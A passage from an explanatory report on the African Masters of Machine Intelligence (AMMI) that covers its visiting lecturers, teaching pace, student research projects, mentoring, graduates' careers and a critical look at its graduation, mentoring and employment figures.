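| Michael Bronstein | Imperial, IDSIA and Twitter in 2021 | Geometric deep learning | 2021, 2022 |
| Petar Veličković | DeepMind and University of Cambridge | Geometric deep learning | 2021, 2022 |
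| Natalia Neverova | Facebook in 2019 | Computer vision | 2025 |

Zemel and Pitassi brought two graduate students, David Madras and Elliot Creager, whom Gormely also counts as guest lecturers. The source for Veličković's employers is the notice for an online talk (Veličković, in *Geometric Deep Learning*), and the source for Neverova's is the 2019 speaker list of the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning summer school. Tondji's copy of the reinforcement learning materials doesn't name the lecturer.

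Cho lists teaching at AMMI every year from 2019 to 2022. According to his speaker biography for AMLD, a machine-learning conference, he left Facebook, an AMMI sponsor, in May 2020, so he was not its employee for at least two of those years. Vert and van der Maaten have also returned repeatedly, and both taught Mabiala's class in 2024. Returning lecturers already know what the students find hard, so these repeat visits make the system less precarious than it looks.

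### Strengths and weaknesses

The main attraction is that students learn from prominent researchers. Tunde Ajayi, a former high school teacher, knew almost no machine learning when he arrived in Ghana. His lecturers included Cho, who had helped develop a widely used type of recurrent network, and van der Maaten, who had helped develop a popular method for visualising complex data. When he looked one of his lecturers up online and realised who it was, he ran shouting to his classmates. The teaching was also very current, since AMMI students were taught the geometric course in the same year that the draft of its book appeared. Lecturers benefit too, and Deisenroth writes that some class discussions had a lasting effect on how he thinks and explains things.

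Ajayi needed months to make sense of the classes. In *Life as an African Masters of Machine Intelligence (AMMI) Student* (2020), he credits his flatmates, the tutors and online courses with helping him, and wishes he had taken the online courses sooner. He also helped start a study group on language a few weeks into the year, and language became his favourite subject because he came to the lectures prepared. Fadel Thior, who had more background, told Gormely that ten minutes of teaching could take a week to digest, and that the class did in three weeks what other universities spread over two or three months. In AIMS's *The Timely Launch of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI)* (2021), Ahmed Eltayeb Khalid, also from the first cohort, called the content "both brief and broad".

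The pace is probably the most serious weakness, and a better lecturer can't do much about it. A student who doesn't understand kernels until week five can only ask the tutors questions, because Vert has left by then.

Visiting lecturers also can't easily see what their colleagues have covered. Deisenroth's 2018 syllabus included gradient descent and graphical models, though the first cohort later had separate courses on optimization and graphical models. He also taught maximum a posteriori estimation, which finds the most probable weights given the data and a prior belief about them. If that prior is a bell curve centred on zero, the method gives the same formula as ridge regression. The first cohort therefore met the same formula twice, under different names and with different justifications. The repetition is very useful if somebody points it out, and a resident tutor who has followed both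 modules is best placed to do so.

Inadequate equipment can also hinder teaching. Matekenya wanted his students in Rwanda to work with datasets of more than two terabytes, but their desktop computers had 16 gigabytes of memory. His course was not part of AMMI, and it is unclear whether AMMI's students had better machines. However, a lecturer who arrives for three weeks has little time to fix such a problem.

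Deisenroth thought the degree would not have been possible in the same way without Facebook and Google, and Facebook had promised its researchers' time as well as cash. He mentions no fee for visitors beyond their expenses. If there is none, the lecturers or their employers bear much of the cost of the teaching. Relying on company support also makes the teaching less secure than at a university with permanent staff under contract, because a company can withdraw its support with one budget decision.

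### Alumni as lecturers

Cissé hoped AMMI's own alumni would end this dependence. At the launch in October 2018, he spoke of his "secret dream" that within five years they would teach every course and be among the best scientists in the field.

That has not happened. Mabiala's pages name the lecturers of five courses in 2024 and 2025, and only one of the five is an alumnus. Vert taught kernel methods, van der Maaten and Neverova taught the two parts of computer vision, and Cissé taught the foundations course, according to *Foundation of Machine Learning*. Mabiala's *Optimization for Machine Learning* credits the optimization course to Lionel Tondji, "a former student of AMMI", who set programming assignments and quizzes much as Vert had done in 2019. Alumni may have taught some of the courses for which Mabiala gives no lecturer.

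Even a member of AMMI's first class who went almost straight into research could hardly have become an established scientist in the five years to late 2023. Tondji, for example, graduated in 2019, spent a period at Google as an AI resident, and then went to Braunschweig in Germany for a doctorate in convex optimization, according to AIMS's *#AlumoftheWeek* (2022). He was still working on the doctorate in October 2022.

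Alumni have taken over more of the tutoring. Aisha Alaagib, from the first cohort, planned to return to AIMS as a tutor and researcher in 2020. A later graduate assisted with AMMI's courses until April 2024, and Mabiala became a resident tutor for the 2025 class. Tutoring is a more modest role than lecturing, but it lasts all year, and these tutors have taken the course themselves. Alumni who lecture may well live in Europe or North America, so AMMI would still have to fly them in.

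## The final project, mentoring and what graduates did next

The AMMI year ends with a supervised project. *AMMI- 2019/2020 list of Courses* describes it only as "Final Project with Supervision", but lists topics for every course.

Deisenroth invited academics to supervise AIMS projects remotely, and he hoped Imperial and AIMS Rwanda would supervise some jointly. Remote supervision suits the degree because most of its lecturers leave before the projects start. It is unclear how many students had a remote supervisor rather than one on campus.

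The final project is probably the best test of whether students can do research on their own after so many fast courses. However, AMMI doesn't explain on its website what students hand in, how long they have, who chooses the topics, who marks the work, whether students present their results or whether anyone has failed. Students on AIMS's mathematics degree write dissertations, some of which Deisenroth supervised before AMMI existed, and AMMI may require them too.

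### Research by students and graduates

Some students and graduates have described their research publicly. None of the three examples below is labelled a "final project", and at least two continued or began after the degree.

The first is about trade. Kobby Panford-Quainoo, from the first cohort, worked with one researcher in Montreal and another in Lausanne, according to the slides by Panford-Quainoo, Bose and Defferrard, in *Bilateral Trade Modeling with Graph Neural Networks*. They wanted to predict which countries trade with each other. Economists often use the gravity model, which estimates the trade *F* between two countries from the sizes of their economies and the distance *D* between them:

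*F* = *M* × GDP₁ × GDP₂ / *D*

Here *M* is a constant, so doubling the distance halves the predicted trade. Economists usually add terms for culture or politics, which take expert knowledge to define. The team tried to learn the pattern directly from trade records instead.

Their data covered 111 countries in one year, with 38 facts about each country and 476 trade links. They hid a fifth of the data and trained a graph autoencoder to recover the missing links. This kind of network gives each country a short list of numbers based on its own profile and those of its trading partners. The standard version then multiplies two countries' lists entry by entry and adds the results. For example, the lists (2, 1) and (1, 1) give 3, while (2, 1) and (−1, −1) give −3, so the first pair has a higher predicted chance of trading.

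The review copy, *Bilateral Trade Modelling with Graph Neural Networks* (2020), reports accuracy of up to 98%. The figure is an AUC, the ranking measure Vert used for his cancer task. It is a very good score, but it doesn't mean that 98% of predicted links would be right. Only 476 of the 6,105 possible pairs of countries have a link. If a cut-off caught 95% of the links and wrongly flagged 5% of the other pairs, the model would predict 452 real links and 281 false ones, so nearly two in five predictions would be wrong.

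The team also sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. Their best model was right 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the best model that ignored trade links. The test set had about 22 countries, so the better model classified less than one more country correctly on average. Most of the useful information was evidently in the country profiles.

The authors consulted one of their references on 31 December 2019, months after the first cohort should have finished, so the paper isn't simply a final project handed in at the end of the degree, though it may have grown out of one.

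The second example is a project Mabiala described while he was a student in 2024. With colleagues from Tunisia, Senegal and DR Congo, he was comparing reinforcement learning models that plan routes for electric vehicles. The models also used graph neural networks. The team wanted to judge both the routes and how explainable each model's decisions were. He doesn't give the data or any results.

The third comes from Prince Mensah, who has a master's in machine learning from AIMS, presumably AMMI. In *Physics informed Transformer-VAE for biophysical parameter estimation*, Mensah, Aderinto and colleagues (2025) estimated the leaf area and chlorophyll of vegetation from satellite images. An existing physical model, PROSAIL, does the reverse by computing reflected light from the properties of the leaves, canopy and soil. Estimating those properties from the light is harder because different combinations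 of them can produce nearly the same light.

The team trained a network to estimate the properties and then ran the estimates through PROSAIL. If the light PROSAIL predicted differed from the light given to the network, backpropagation adjusted the network's weights, while PROSAIL stayed fixed. The team used 500,000 simulated examples, so training required no leaf measurements or satellite images. On field measurements, including some from a Spanish farm and an English wood, the network did about as well as methods trained on real images. The test sites were all in Europe, so its accuracy on African crops is still unknown.

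### The mentoring chain

According to AMMI's *About* page, senior researchers mentor the students during the year. Deisenroth describes these mentors as international experts who help students join the wider research community. The students are expected to become mentors themselves.

In return, applicants must agree to mentor an undergraduate at their previous institution while they are enrolled, and an AMMI student after they graduate (AMMI's *Admissions* page). Deisenroth says students in the first cohort could also mentor a high school student in their home country. Mentoring could help AMMI find applicants, because the undergraduates hear about the degree from someone taking it.

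AMMI doesn't say how it matches mentors with students, how often they meet or whether it checks that graduates keep their promise. At first there were too few graduates for each student to have a separate one as a mentor, with at most 31 for the second class of 77. Most of that class would have had no graduate mentor unless some graduates took several students each. By 2024 there were well over 100 graduates for a class of 15.

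### From Kigali to the Vector Institute

The best-documented example of a course leading to a job is the one Richard Zemel, the Vector Institute's research director, taught with Toniann Pitassi to the first cohort in Kigali. The students impressed him so much that he offered six of them, about a fifth of the class, research internships at Vector in Canada. Gormely names five interns: Irene Kameni, Panford-Quainoo, Ines Birimahire, Fadel Thior and Aisha Alaagib.

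Thior worked with Anna Goldenberg, and Alaagib worked with Sanja Fidler on models that combine different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. By January 2020 the internships were over, and Alaagib had co-written a paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Thior was about to start another internship at Mila, Vector's sister institute in Montreal.

Both planned to get more experience abroad and then go home, and were interested in contributing to AI in Africa through teaching. Alaagib later worked as a research assistant at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, on learning from satellite and aerial data. GIM International's undated biography, *Aisha Alaagib*, says she is based in Saudi Arabia, works on language-model evaluation and geospatial AI, among other things, and is still active in the African AI community. Thior's career after Mila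 is harder to trace.

The visiting-lecturer system clearly made a difference here. Zemel offered the places because he had taught the students. He told Gormely that it is very difficult for Africans to enter the graduate-student pipeline. Zemel would probably never have met the students if they had taken a good online course instead, though they might have learned the same material.

### Laboratories and doctorates

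Other graduates also went to Montreal. Mila's *Mustafa Alghali* describes an AMMI graduate's internship on generative models for humanitarian problems, with Yoshua Bengio among his supervisors. Mila also took on a graduate as a summer intern to study tensor factorization, which AMMI had taught in 2019/20. Mohamed Eldaw Elabbas, a Sudanese graduate with a machine-learning master's from AIMS Senegal, interned at Polytechnique Montréal through a fellowship scheme, according to IVADO's *Advancing AI research in Africa and Canada* (2024). Another participant in the scheme planned to stay for a doctorate.

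Graduates could do research without leaving Africa at Google's laboratory in Accra. It hosted several AIMS researchers, some of them AMMI alumni, in the three years to mid-2022 (TechAfrica News, 2022). Abigail Annkah, who took the degree in Rwanda, was an AI resident at Google and then became a research engineer there, according to AMLD Africa's *Events*. Some researchers went from the Accra laboratory to doctorates in Europe, including Tondji and another member of the first cohort, who went to Göttingen.

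In December 2024, Mensah began a research fellowship at InstaDeep, an AI company founded in Tunisia, and was still looking for a doctoral place in 2025.

These careers are impressive, but they aren't a fair sample of what graduates did next. Researchers often keep a public web page because they need people to read their papers and offer them positions. A graduate who builds fraud-detection software for a bank in Nairobi has less reason to keep one.

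### Graduation and mentoring figures

AMMI's home page gives a graduation rate of 91% and a total of 669 students mentored by AMMI alumni. Neither figure has a date or a definition. The newest item on the page is about an application deadline in October 2023, so the figures may be from around then.

The 91% graduation rate could be the share of everyone admitted who finished, or only of those who reached the final project. No whole number of graduates gives 91% for the first class of 31 students (28 would make 90% and 29 would make 94%) or for the class of 39 that started in January 2021. The rate does fit the second class (70 out of 77), the 2021–22 class (32 out of 35) and several classes combined.

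A rate of 91% would be good but not surprising, because AMMI chooses its students carefully, pays their living costs and houses them next to their classrooms. We also don't know how AMMI marks the work, so we can't tell how hard it is to fail.

AIMS overstated the number of graduates in August 2021, when it wrote that close to 200 people had graduated from AMMI. The first two classes had only 108 students between them, and the third had started that January. The total comes close to 200 only if it includes the third class and the 2021–22 class. That makes 182 students admitted, many of whom can't have graduated by then.

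The mentoring figure of 669 is harder to explain. If each of those 182 students mentored one undergraduate, and every student after the first class had one AMMI graduate as a mentor, that would make 182 + 151 = 333 people, about half the reported number. Graduates may have mentored several people each, or AMMI may have counted everyone who attended a workshop or a talk. Adding a missing class or two would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Even if the figure is right, we wouldn't know whether a mentor spent an hour or a year with each student.

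### How much credit the teaching deserves

According to AIMS, 81% of AMMI graduates were employed in December 2022, the highest share for any of its master's degrees, compared with 59% for its main mathematics degree. This is encouraging, but the comparison isn't fair because many mathematics graduates go on to further study, some of them at AMMI. Companies were also looking for people who could build machine-learning systems, regardless of how good their courses had been.

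A larger problem is that AMMI admits people who were likely to do well anyway. Kiilu, a student in the 2022 class, already had a first-class degree in statistics and a master's from AIMS Rwanda. Mensah has two master's degrees from AIMS, and Thior was building a chatbot before he applied. If, for example, 25 of 30 graduates find research jobs, but 20 of them would have found similar jobs without AMMI, then only five have those jobs because of the degree.

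AMMI could estimate that second number by tracking the applicants who narrowly missed a place. They would resemble the weakest admitted students quite closely, so a large difference between the two groups' later careers would be good evidence that the degree works. The study would cost little compared with teaching a class, since applicants submit their CVs and contact details.

No independent evaluation of AMMI seems to have been published. British and Canadian funders planned a review of the AIMS network that included a survey of alumni and employers' views, but it covered the network's master's programme, research and industry links as a whole.

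My own reading of the cases is that AMMI's contacts have probably helped graduates at least as much as its lessons.

### Staying in Africa or leaving

Cissé wanted AMMI to train scientists who would advance machine intelligence across Africa. Some students had similar plans. Abdalgader Aboubakar, for example, told AIMS that he hoped to improve agriculture in Sudan. The programme's aim as stated on the admissions page is broader and includes laboratories "in Africa and beyond", so a graduate who joins one in Paris also meets it.

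The risk of bringing in lecturers from foreign laboratories is that they will train Africa's best students to work in such laboratories. The Vector internships show how easily this can happen despite good intentions. Leaving isn't always permanent, though. Tondji moved to Germany and later came back to Mbour to teach.

AIMS publishes figures on where its alumni live, but only for the whole network. When it had 960 graduates, AIMS said 60% lived in Africa. By August 2026 it had more than 4,100 alumni and put "retention within Africa" at 74% (AIMS, 2026). More graduates may now be staying, but the rise could also come from the network's growth, because a larger share of alumni may have graduated too recently to have left.

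The share of AMMI graduates who stay in Africa could be lower, because students meet foreign employers during the year and can easily use their skills anywhere. But machine-learning engineers can also work remotely for a foreign company while living in Dakar or Kigali, and a count of residents would include them among those who stayed.

Doctoral places probably matter most for graduates who want to do research. Deisenroth expected AIMS Rwanda to offer doctoral and research posts in machine learning in 2019, and AIMS now lists machine learning among the fields for doctorates at its own centres. AIMS doesn't say how many AMMI graduates have taken one of these doctoral places.
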